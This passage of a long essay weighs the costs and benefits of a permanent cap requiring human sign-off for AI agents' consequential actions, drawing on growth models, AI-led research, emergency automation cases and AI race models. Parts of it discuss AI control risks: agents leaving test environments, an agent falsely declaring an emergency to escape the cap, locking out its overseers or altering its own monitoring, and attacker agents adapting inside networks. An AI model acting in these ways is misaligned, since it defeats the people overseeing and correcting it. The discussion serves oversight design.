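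The 80% figure is an upper bound, because sign-off caused only part of that waiting. If sign-off caused a tenth of the waiting, it would lengthen the mathematics project by 1.9 days, or 19%, and the drug project by about 0.2%. A cap that covered many more actions than Anthropic's staff were approving could cause a larger share of the waiting.

Faster agents would widen the gap between the two projects because reviewers would take just as long to respond. With agents 200 times faster than people and the same 19 days of waiting, the mathematics project would take about 4.5 times as long as it would without sign-off, while the drug project would still take only about 2% longer.

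### Weak links

Economists have extended this reasoning from single projects to whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks, all of them essential. They combine the outputs of the tasks, *Y*ᵢ, into a total:

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ measures how easily extra output from one task makes up for a shortage of another, and Jones and Tonetti set it below 1. When σ is one half, the total is 1 divided by the sum of the 1/*Y*ᵢ, which has the same form as Amdahl's law. Two tasks with an output of 1 each give a total of 0.5, and making one of them infinitely productive only doubles the total, because the other task is a weak link that still limits it.

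A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive (Jones 2026, *AI and Our Economic Future*). People still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

A permanent sign-off requirement would leave humans with one more task that could never be automated. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, productivity growth through 2023 would have been 87% lower. A cap on consequential actions would prevent far less automation than that. The estimate is also preliminary, and it relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms automated in each year, a method Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic".

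Their projections suggest that a cap would reduce growth little at first and much more later. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. No real economy will have infinite income. But if an essential research step always needed a person's approval, that step would be a permanent weak link, and growth in the model would never explode.

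*GATE* (2025), another model of AI and growth, does not yet include rules that reserve tasks for people, so it can't estimate the economic cost of a cap. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit on growth is the cost of human verification. If so, people would do much of the checking with or without a cap, and the cap would add only the checks they would otherwise have skipped.

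### Proofs and the people who check them

A 2026 effort in mathematics closely resembled the first of the two projects. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. They proved that a smooth flow under a smooth outside force can reach a point where the equations stop giving a smooth solution. If each agent had needed one 30-second approval an hour, the reviews would have taken one person about 7,300 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work.

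A cap on consequential actions would not have required those approvals, because the agents were only reasoning and computing. This assumes that agents stay inside their test environment, which OpenAI's agents have not always done.

Publication is the consequential step, and people checked at least one major result before releasing it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) describe how their committee of five experts examined a proof about a theory in particle physics. A computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, but the committee had to determine whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. The theorem was initially a bit too weak, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work. Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the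 definitions with standard ones on 3 November and reported on 25 November that they had finished.

The committee withheld the proof during its check, which is close to requiring sign-off before publication. Its members still favour a short, fixed hold. But on 25 November they released all the other OpenAI material they had, marked as unassessed, because they thought the physics community should decide whether to delay results at all.

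Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, explains why people are still needed. Its example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this within two lines of code, but other statements are much longer. One AI-written version of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, draws on more than 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. At 200 lines an hour, a person could check the definitions in about 28 hours, but reading everything would take more than 1,250.

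Mathematicians want such checks even without a cap, so the checks are part of the five days of human work in the mathematics project. Mistakes in published proofs are also fairly easy to undo. OpenAI released 722 papers in October, and three retractions over a sign error have followed. A permanent limit on publishing proofs would therefore prevent little harm, except where the result is dangerous, such as a way to break widely used encryption.

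### From databases to patients

Agents can also do a lot of biology on computers alone. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) describes a 21-hour search by about 950 agents. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, then identified 3,500 candidate systems and chose 20 for closer study.

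A cap that exempts reading and computing would not have required sign-off for any of this. People carried out all the laboratory experiments. A stricter cap that required approval for each of the 3,500 candidates would have added about 290 hours of review at five minutes each, while reviewing only the final 20 would have taken less than two hours.

Such a cap would also bring back the shortage of expert attention that the agents were meant to solve. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search software finds only the kinds of novelty its makers specified in advance. Experts can spot other oddities, but there are too few of them to search databases that double in size every four years. One of the agents noticed an unusual pattern of repeated DNA beside an enzyme's gene, which led to the discovery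 reported in the paper.

Scientists disagree about how independently the agents worked. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes only "high-level direction" from its scientists. Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If he is right, the 21 hours don't include all the human work. Either way, they don't include the experiments needed to discover what the enzyme system does, which nobody yet knows.

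Engineers have typically spent months designing a protein that binds to a particular target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes how Anthropic gave two Claude models a long prompt and a large pool of processors, then left them to work, in one case for 48 hours. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports an overall success rate in laboratory tests of more than 20% across 15 targets, with rates for individual targets ranging from zero to 90%.

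Ordering the laboratory tests is the main step here that a cap might cover. If a person took a day to approve the order, the two days of design would become three, still far less than months. Anthropic also expects that experts who guided Claude would get better results, so not all the time people spend on such work is lost.

For Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, little of the time remaining before approval depends on agents. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had given the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. The company plans to recruit 320 patients at 47 centres in China for the 52-week trial, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026).

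If agents handled the trial's administration and waited a day for each of 20 consecutive approvals, the trial would take 20 days longer. That would add 1.6% to about three and a half years, or less if some of the waiting overlapped with treatment. People already approve the most serious steps in drug development, including the start of a trial and the sale of the drug. Even Anthropic, which wants scientists to use its agents, advises them to stay involved. R&D World quotes the company's life sciences lead, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, warning against letting Claude "write clinical trials and communicate directly with FDA", the US drug regulator, without oversight.

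### If medicine speeds up

Human sign-off adds relatively little delay in medicine because everything else is slow, but that may change. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He was describing AI that would do everything a biologist does, including designing and directing experiments.

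By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if at least 90% of the process gets faster. Faster computing alone can't achieve that in the drug project, where agents do a tenth of the work. Amodei accepts that experiments and trials take time, but he thinks AI would find ways around many of these limits. He argues that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect an effect. Covid vaccines, which worked very well, gained approval in about nine months.

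The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. If a new drug had twice the effect that researchers expect from rentosertib, and patients' results varied as much, a trial would need about 80 patients instead of 320. Recruiting them would be much quicker, but researchers would still have to wait 52 weeks if they wanted to measure the decline in lung function over that period.

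Many economists expect obstacles of this kind to determine the pace of progress. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews work concluding that hard-to-improve research steps will limit AI's effect on the supply of new ideas. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) finds strong reasons in Jones's article to expect AI to have a modest effect on medium-term growth, even if it keeps improving rapidly.

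Others think economists underestimate how many weak links AI will remove. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to this question. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) expects automation to arrive sooner than Jones does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considered.

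Ordinary engineering can remove some obstacles. In Anthropic's *Agents in biology*, even the strongest models made too many mistakes retrieving virus sequences from a public database. When researchers gave the agents a conventional program to do the retrieval, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. But a faster database doesn't make a patient's lungs change any sooner, so we can infer little about trials from progress on data.

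People who share Amodei's optimism should expect sign-off to hold medicine back more than skeptics expect. Two days of waiting for sign-off would lengthen a 100-day drug project by 2%. If AI made the whole project ten times faster, the same wait would lengthen it by 20%, and the delay could result in considerable loss of life. If trials stay slow, a cap on agents' actions in drug development would cause little delay, even if it were permanent.

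### AI research done by AI

Removing sign-off would probably save the most time in AI research, because agents can write the code, run the experiments and study the results almost entirely on computers. It would also be most dangerous there, because the research may produce a more capable agent that then does the next round of research.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that AI able to do the work of the best human AI researchers would make AI research progress about 25 times faster, so a year's research would take about 15 days. The table shows how much of this speed-up would remain if work stopped while agents waited for people.

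| What needs sign-off during a year's worth of research | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6 days | 25 times |
| 50 experiments, with a four-hour wait for each | 22.9 days | 16 times |
| 50 experiments, with a one-day wait for each | 64.6 days | 5.7 times |
| 10 major decisions, with a three-day wait for each | 44.6 days | 8.2 times |

At today's pace, human review of ten major decisions spread over a year would add at most 30 days, or about 8%. If agents could do a year's research in 15 days, the same 30-day delay would triple the total time to 45 days. A short list of permanent limits could therefore slow scientific research greatly, even though it would have little effect in most fields.

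These figures depend on a forecast and on invented waiting times. The closest measurements, from Anthropic's staff and customers, don't separate the effect of sign-off from other causes of delay or from differences between users, and they come from work that people still directed. Nobody can yet observe how much faster AI research would go if people stopped directing it. Human judgement about which experiments are worth running may be part of why the research goes well.

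Exempting reading and computing keeps a cap from greatly slowing research in mathematics and biology, but the same exemption would be unsafe in AI research. A training run can produce an agent with new abilities or different aims, and a code change can alter the software that monitors agents. A cap on AI research would therefore have to cover some computing steps, such as starting a large training run, giving a new model internet access, or changing its monitoring. It could exempt small experiments that run in isolation and whose results people inspect before using them.

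There is a strong case for reviewing each new model, because good evidence about one may not apply to its successor. But the delays would add up. Suppose the first model takes six months to build, and each one helps its makers build the next in 30% less time. Ten models would take about 19 months without reviews, and about 29 with a one-month human review of each. Without reviews, the tenth would take about a week to build, and build times would keep shrinking, at least until computing power or something else ran short. With reviews, people would never have to deal with more than 12 new models a year.

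People who want the benefits of AI as soon as possible would call this delay the largest loss in all of science, while those who fear losing control would say the delay is the purpose of the rule, because it gives people time to examine each model before it helps build another.

Jones's working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the second person some support. Jones observes that weak links may slow AI's benefits while speeding up its risks. A hospital can't make full use of a better model until trials, staff and equipment catch up. But damage to a single link can do great harm, so someone who uses a model to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy. If he is right, slower AI research would at first cost the economy much less than the table suggests, because other weak links would have delayed most of the gains anyway.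 The loss would grow as people removed those links, and it would continue indefinitely under a permanent cap.

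## Emergencies that leave no time to ask

Waiting for approval delays a research group's result, but in an emergency the same wait can make the right action useless. People therefore often cite emergencies as the clearest argument against a permanent cap. Aviation, power grids and finance have for decades let machines act without human approval, and official investigators have studied both the rescues and the disasters.

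### When waiting for a person costs lives

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were on a collision course at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and, when a collision is close, signals one crew to climb and the other to descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, reconstructs the last minute. The controller in Zurich noticed the danger too late and instructed the Tupolev to descend. Seconds afterwards, TCAS signalled the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew began to descend about two seconds later, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller's instruction to descend. The planes collided near the town of Überlingen 36 seconds after the TCAS signals, and all 71 people aboard died.

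The Boeing's crew descended without asking the controller for permission and reported the descent to him 23 seconds after the signal, with 13 seconds left. If they had been required to wait for his approval, they would have lost most of the time in which the manoeuvre could work. He was also badly placed to give it, because his employer had for years tolerated one of the two night controllers resting when traffic was light.

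The planes collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, not simply because a machine was right and a person was wrong. The Boeing had descended about 1,100 feet when it hit the Tupolev. The planes would have missed each other if the Tupolev's crew had obeyed TCAS, but also if the Boeing's crew had ignored it and stayed level. BFU found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a page for pilots, the International Civil Aviation Organization now puts the TCAS signal above the controller's instruction. Because people set that rule in advance, crews don't have to decide which to follow in 36 seconds.

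With TCAS, a pilot still moves the controls, but the US Air Force's Auto GCAS takes over an F-16 that is about to hit the ground and pulls it up. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness under high g-forces. The system rolled his aircraft upright and he survived. No sign-off rule could have worked, because the only person who could have approved the manoeuvre was unconscious.

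Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the automatic ground collision avoidance system, credits it in *Auto GCAS* with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory also estimates that 75% of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of those, which would be about 74% of all F-16 deaths. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override the system, so a person keeps a veto even though nobody approves its actions in advance.

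Power grids depend on automatic action even more. When a tree touches a high-voltage line, a protective relay detects the abnormal current and opens a circuit breaker, usually in about a tenth of a second. If an operator had to approve this first, the equipment would often burn before the approval came.

Relays also helped cause one of the largest blackouts in history. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio measured low voltage and high current on an overloaded line, a pattern that resembles a short circuit, and disconnected it. The load moved to other lines, other relays disconnected those, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Yet the joint task force that investigated found that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron beforehand could have averted the collapse. The operators, whose alarm software had failed, didn't do this, but an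 automatic system might have.

### When the machine was wrong

The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS read only one. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, that sensor was wrong and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. On the first flight, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the crash. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew didn't know what was pushing the nose down.

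MCAS and Auto GCAS both take control from a pilot to make one narrow manoeuvre. But the original MCAS could repeat its manoeuvre without limit, and it kept acting on a single sensor's reading while a conscious pilot was correcting it. Boeing's redesign still acts without asking for approval, but it compares both sensors, activates only once per event and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

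On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital had new software on seven of eight servers, while the eighth ran old code that kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Employees tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which spread the fault to them.

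A person could not have approved about 1,500 orders a second. An automatic stop triggered when the firm's losses or holdings passed a limit would have saved most of the money. The case is evidence for limiting what a machine can do, and for letting a second machine stop it without asking a person.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had more time and far more at stake. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more and partly because ground radar showed nothing. He was right, as the system had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. He did not control any weapons, but his report informed the people who did, and a retaliatory launch could not have been taken back. Few people who support pre-authorisation elsewhere want it for nuclear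 weapons.

### What separates the two groups

| Case | Automatic action | Can people undo it? | Evidence it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Signals one crew to climb, the other to descend | Yes, within a minute | Signals from both aircraft |
| Auto GCAS | One roll and pull-up | Yes, and the pilot can override it | Position, speed and a map of the terrain |
| Protective relay | Disconnects one line | Usually, within seconds or minutes | Current and voltage at the line |
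| MCAS | Pushes the nose down, without limit | Each push, but not the crash | One sensor |
| Knight Capital | Trades shares, without limit | Only by selling at a loss | No check on whether the order was already filled |
| Soviet warning system | None; it alerted Petrov | Not if a launch had followed | A new satellite system, with no radar confirmation |

The successful systems make one small, reversible move based on good measurements. None of these properties is enough on its own. A relay's move is small and reversible, but thousands of relays can make the same move together, and people can't quickly undo that across eight states. With MCAS, the moves added up over time, even though any single push was harmless.

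The table also weakens the emergency argument against a cap on AI agents, because none of these systems is an agent. They follow fixed rules that engineers wrote in advance, so a permanent cap on agents would leave all of them running. The only loss in emergencies would be the extra value an agent could add in situations the fixed rules don't cover.

### How fast intruders move

Computer security is the best place to look for that extra value, because emergencies are frequent, attackers adapt, and both sides already use agents. Published speeds vary widely, partly because sources measure different things.

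According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Akira Ransomware Haul Surpasses $244M in Illicit Proceeds* (2025), US agencies warned in November 2025 that the Akira ransomware group had sometimes stolen data just over two hours after getting in. Security companies, which sell faster defences, report shorter times. CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first foothold to another machine or a more privileged account. It averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds.

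Google's Mandiant investigators measured how long criminals who break into a network take to hand their access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first criminal now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, which leaves little to hand over. The figure measures only the handoff, not how long the attackers take to do damage.

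Attackers' agents adapt quickly too. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes one inside an Argentine healthcare organisation's network. It didn't have to wait for anyone's approval, and it changed tactics 29 seconds after the defences blocked it. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that controls access to the network.

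If breakout times averaged 29 minutes and were exponentially distributed (a rough assumption), 16% of intruders would break out while a defender waited five minutes for approval. With a 30-minute wait, 64% would, and nearly all would if the reviewer were asleep.

But approval is often a small part of the delay. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days between an intrusion and its discovery, and 122 days for espionage. Permission to act at once doesn't help a company that hasn't noticed the intruder, and a five-minute sign-off adds almost nothing to a two-week delay.

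### Who should act first

In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, argues for responding to some security alerts without waiting for a person, but not for using an AI agent to do it. Some alerts, such as one for software copying passwords out of a computer's memory, are hardly ever false. MalwareTech recommends that these immediately trigger disconnecting the machine from the network and locking the user's account, since staff can reconnect a laptop later but can't undo ransomware across a whole network. Most security products can already do this with a fixed rule.

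According to the post, attacks were moving faster than people could respond long before AI. In 2003, the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, so a one-minute wait for approval would have let that number grow about 130-fold. The post also argues that faster analysis probably doesn't help much when the slow step comes afterwards. If an agent identifies an attack instantly but the company takes 30 minutes to agree on a response, the average intruder still has time to get out, which takes 29 minutes.

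MalwareTech also maintained in September that attacks run by AI were extremely rare, but on 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers are combining security-testing tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and learn immediately from their failures. MalwareTech's post also cited a model that failed seven of ten attempts on a simulated network from the UK AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that by 1 December two models had solved the institute's hardest such test, which had no deliberately planted flaw.

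The post's advice has held up better than its forecast. The NCSC found that the attacks it had seen exploited no new weaknesses, and thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of them. The tools were also easy to detect, though later ones may not be. A company that follows that practice will face fewer emergencies in which sign-off matters.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Martin (2026) summarises his reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker usually loses nothing when an attempt fails, while a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. An attacker's agent also gets a clear signal when it succeeds, which a defender's agent often lacks.

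The same agency is planning for the opposite with its Cyber Shield project, which would pair agents that probe British networks with agents that defend them, "without necessarily needing human intervention", as Computer Weekly puts it. The NCSC expects fully autonomous attacks that could overwhelm defenders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. But The Record notes that fully autonomous fixing of vulnerabilities doesn't exist yet, and Chismon calls safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem. The two positions are compatible if the cap is revisable, with people approving actions for now while researchers look for evidence that would let people stop approving them.

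The disagreement is easier to see with a little algebra. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the loss from a real attack, and *d* the chance that the loss happens while someone is deciding. Let *D* be the damage from acting on a false alarm, and *c* the share of false alarms a reviewer would reject. If acting in time prevents the whole loss, acting at once is better than waiting when:

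*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c* × *D*

This example assumes a five-minute wait (*d* = 16%), a possible loss of $1 million and a perfect reviewer. If disconnecting an office worker's laptop by mistake costs $200, acting at once is better even if only about one alarm in 800 is real. If disconnecting a hospital's records server by mistake does $1 million of damage, acting at once is better only if the alarm is at least 86% likely to be real. MalwareTech is thinking mainly of laptops and passwords, and Chismon of actions that could bring down a whole company's systems, so both can be right. The criteria in Chismon's framework are how far an automated action reaches, how much it affects, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether people can reverse it. Much the same properties separate Auto GCAS from MCAS.

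### Approval in advance

Supporters of a cap can accept all of this and still keep the cap by pre-authorising some actions. A hospital might decide in advance that if its security software detects password theft on an office laptop, the agent may disconnect that laptop and lock its user's account. The agent could do this for up to 20 laptops a day and would have to notify the security team at once. Everything else would still need sign-off.

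With the figures above, the daily limit would hold the damage to $4,000 a day until someone noticed, even if the agent used this permission wrongly every time. MCAS had no such limit. The hospital also has to choose what happens if nobody responds to the notice. An office laptop can safely stay disconnected until morning, but a machine that nurses use at night may need to reconnect after an hour.

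A strict cap would forbid even pre-authorised action, so its supporters would have to explain what the reviewer adds. Anthropic's trial suggests the reviewer may add very little, as testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw even when they had time to read them. Someone who drafts a pre-authorisation in a quiet week can consult colleagues, test it and think about what could go wrong, which a reviewer with 29 minutes or 27 seconds can't do.

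Pre-authorisation can also weaken a permanent cap without anyone admitting it. If the hospital adds servers to the list after the agent handles laptops well for a year, and then payment systems after a good year with servers, it is letting the agent earn autonomy. A cap stays permanent only if some actions can never be added to the list. The strongest candidates for exclusion are actions people can't undo, which is also why pre-authorisation handles them worst.

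### Emergencies nobody foresaw

A list of emergency actions approved in advance covers only the emergencies people foresaw when they wrote it. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now target backups and the platforms that run many virtual machines at once. An intruder on such a platform can disable every machine it hosts, and disconnecting laptops won't help. Shutting down the platform might help, but it would also take every service offline, so few hospitals would approve it in advance. The list may therefore omit the most valuable action.

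Part of the answer is to approve kinds of action instead of kinds of emergency. Auto GCAS doesn't have to detect whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or lost, because pulling up is right in each case. Disconnecting, locking, pausing and restoring an earlier version are useful against many attacks that nobody has seen before. An agent allowed to take a dozen such actions could respond to a new kind of attack without new permission.

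This works only where a system has a safe state to return to. A trading firm can stop trading, but a plane can't stop in mid-air, and a water company that shuts off its pumps may cause the harm it was trying to avoid. In those cases, a permanent cap could cause losses that no list would prevent.

The cost of a permanent cap in these emergencies depends on how often they occur and how well agents would handle them. In the earlier example of a short list of limits, waiting for a person in a $10 million emergency once a century cost an average of $100,000 a year. If pre-authorised actions prevented nine-tenths of that loss, the remaining cost would be $10,000 a year, not much more than the $7,800 spent on reviews. But if pre-authorisation covered nine-tenths of emergencies and the unforeseen tenth did most of the damage, it would save far less.

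Nobody knows whether an agent would do well in those cases. Nobody can test an agent on an emergency that nobody foresaw, so its record is least useful for predicting how it would act in the situations where its freedom would be most valuable. Petrov did well in a situation his equipment's designers had not expected because he knew something about how wars start that the satellites did not measure. A capable agent might have similar general knowledge, but it might also act confidently on a mistaken reading, and nobody could correct it within a few seconds.

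### An agent that declares its own emergency

Suppose a hospital tried to cover unforeseen cases with a general clause letting the agent do whatever is necessary in an emergency. An agent with bad aims could then escape the cap just by declaring an emergency, and an honest agent could do so by mistake. Martin notes that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. An agent that can misjudge whether it is in a test can misjudge a crisis too.

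The remedy is to let something other than the agent trigger the permission, such as a separate program whose settings and records the agent can't change. It is better still to require two independent detectors to agree. If each gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, both will do so on only one day in a million. But if each catches 95% of real attacks, both will catch only about 90%. These figures don't hold if the detectors share a flaw or the agent can feed both of them false data.

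Even with an outside trigger, an agent could cause a real emergency, for instance by leaving a password where an intruder will find it. An intruder could also set off the alarm on purpose, just as someone can already lock a colleague out of an account by entering the wrong password enough times. The narrow permission protects the hospital in both cases, because the most anyone can gain from a faked emergency is a few disconnected laptops.

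Locking accounts and cutting off machines are defensive moves, but an agent trying to stop people from switching it off would do the same. The pre-authorisation therefore has to exclude the security team's own accounts, the logs and the off-switch. If an intruder took over one of those accounts, they would be safe from the agent until a person acted, so the hospital would have to guard those few accounts by other means, including people on duty at night.

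The trigger must also name a specific event. MalwareTech estimates that an empty web server on the internet would receive hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day, so a permission to exceed the cap "during an attack" would always apply.

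## Losing ground to actors who impose no cap

A defender who must wait for approval may face an attacker who needs none. Companies and governments that compete over AI can be at the same disadvantage. If only some of them adopt a permanent cap, the others get more out of equally capable agents. That advantage will persist if Gwern Branwen is right that agents outperform tools.

Losing ground can reduce safety as well as profit, because the actors who adopt a cap are likely to be the careful ones. Suppose that either a careful developer or a reckless one will build the first AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Without a cap, the careful developer has an 80% chance of getting there first. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if the careful developer is first and 10% if the reckless one is, so the overall risk is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%.

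Now suppose the careful developer adopts a cap that halves its own risk to 1% but lowers its chance of being first to 60%. The overall risk still rises, to 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%. With these figures, the cap increases overall risk if it lowers the developer's chance of being first by more than about nine percentage points.

Amodei (2026) similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI at all may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

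### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much caution teams would choose in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

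Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. As *μ* increases, the race depends more on skill and a team gains less by cutting corners.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Beating an equally careful rival is worth *se* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the chance of a disaster. The gain equals the loss when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses:

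*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, and with enmity and *μ* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). Weak teams therefore take the biggest risks.

If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. To win, the second team would have to accept a safety level Δ below the leader's level, *s*, which would be worth *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team gives up only if letting the leader win is worth at least as much as winning, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without being overtaken.

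These formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning about their rivals' usually raises the risk, because a leader who sees someone close behind cuts its precautions. The exception is the last row, where enmity is low and skill matters little, because a team that knows only that its own capability is low takes more risk than one that can see it is comfortably ahead.

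A permanent cap fits badly with Δ/*e*, because the leader would have to keep its precautions even when its margin no longer covered them. Suppose, under the same assumptions, that one team publicly commits to complete safety anyway, in a two-team race where enmity and *μ* are both 1 and neither team knows either team's capability. The other team becomes more likely to win and so has more to lose from a disaster, which raises its best safety level, *s*, from 0.5 to about 0.82. The committed team wins only a third of the time, but the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%.

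Even if the rival ignores the commitment and stays at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 44%. The commitment raises the chance of disaster only if the team was already very careful. For example, moving from 0.9 to 1 while the rival stays at 0.5 raises it slightly, from 42.8% to 43.8%. The case against acting alone is therefore strongest for an actor that a cap would make only a little safer and whose rivals won't respond.

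In the model, the race ends when one developer wins, and only that developer can cause a disaster. Real developers release one AI system after another, and several developers can do harm at once.

### How long a lead lasts

A leader that adopts a cap stays ahead for a time. If it is *L* months ahead and its pace falls to a fraction *r* of its rival's, the lead shrinks by 1 − *r* months every month and is gone after *L*/(1 − *r*) months. At 80% of the rival's pace, a three-month lead lasts 15 months.

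| Leader's pace as a share of the rival's | A three-month lead lasts | A six-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 80% | 15 months | 30 months |
| 64% | 8 months | 17 months |
| 23% | 4 months | 8 months |
| 0% (a complete halt) | 3 months | 6 months |

The first row matches the cautious assumption that approval prompts reduce programmers' output by 5%. The 64% and 23% rows match the earlier AI research example, in which each of 50 experiments waits four hours or a day, respectively, for sign-off.

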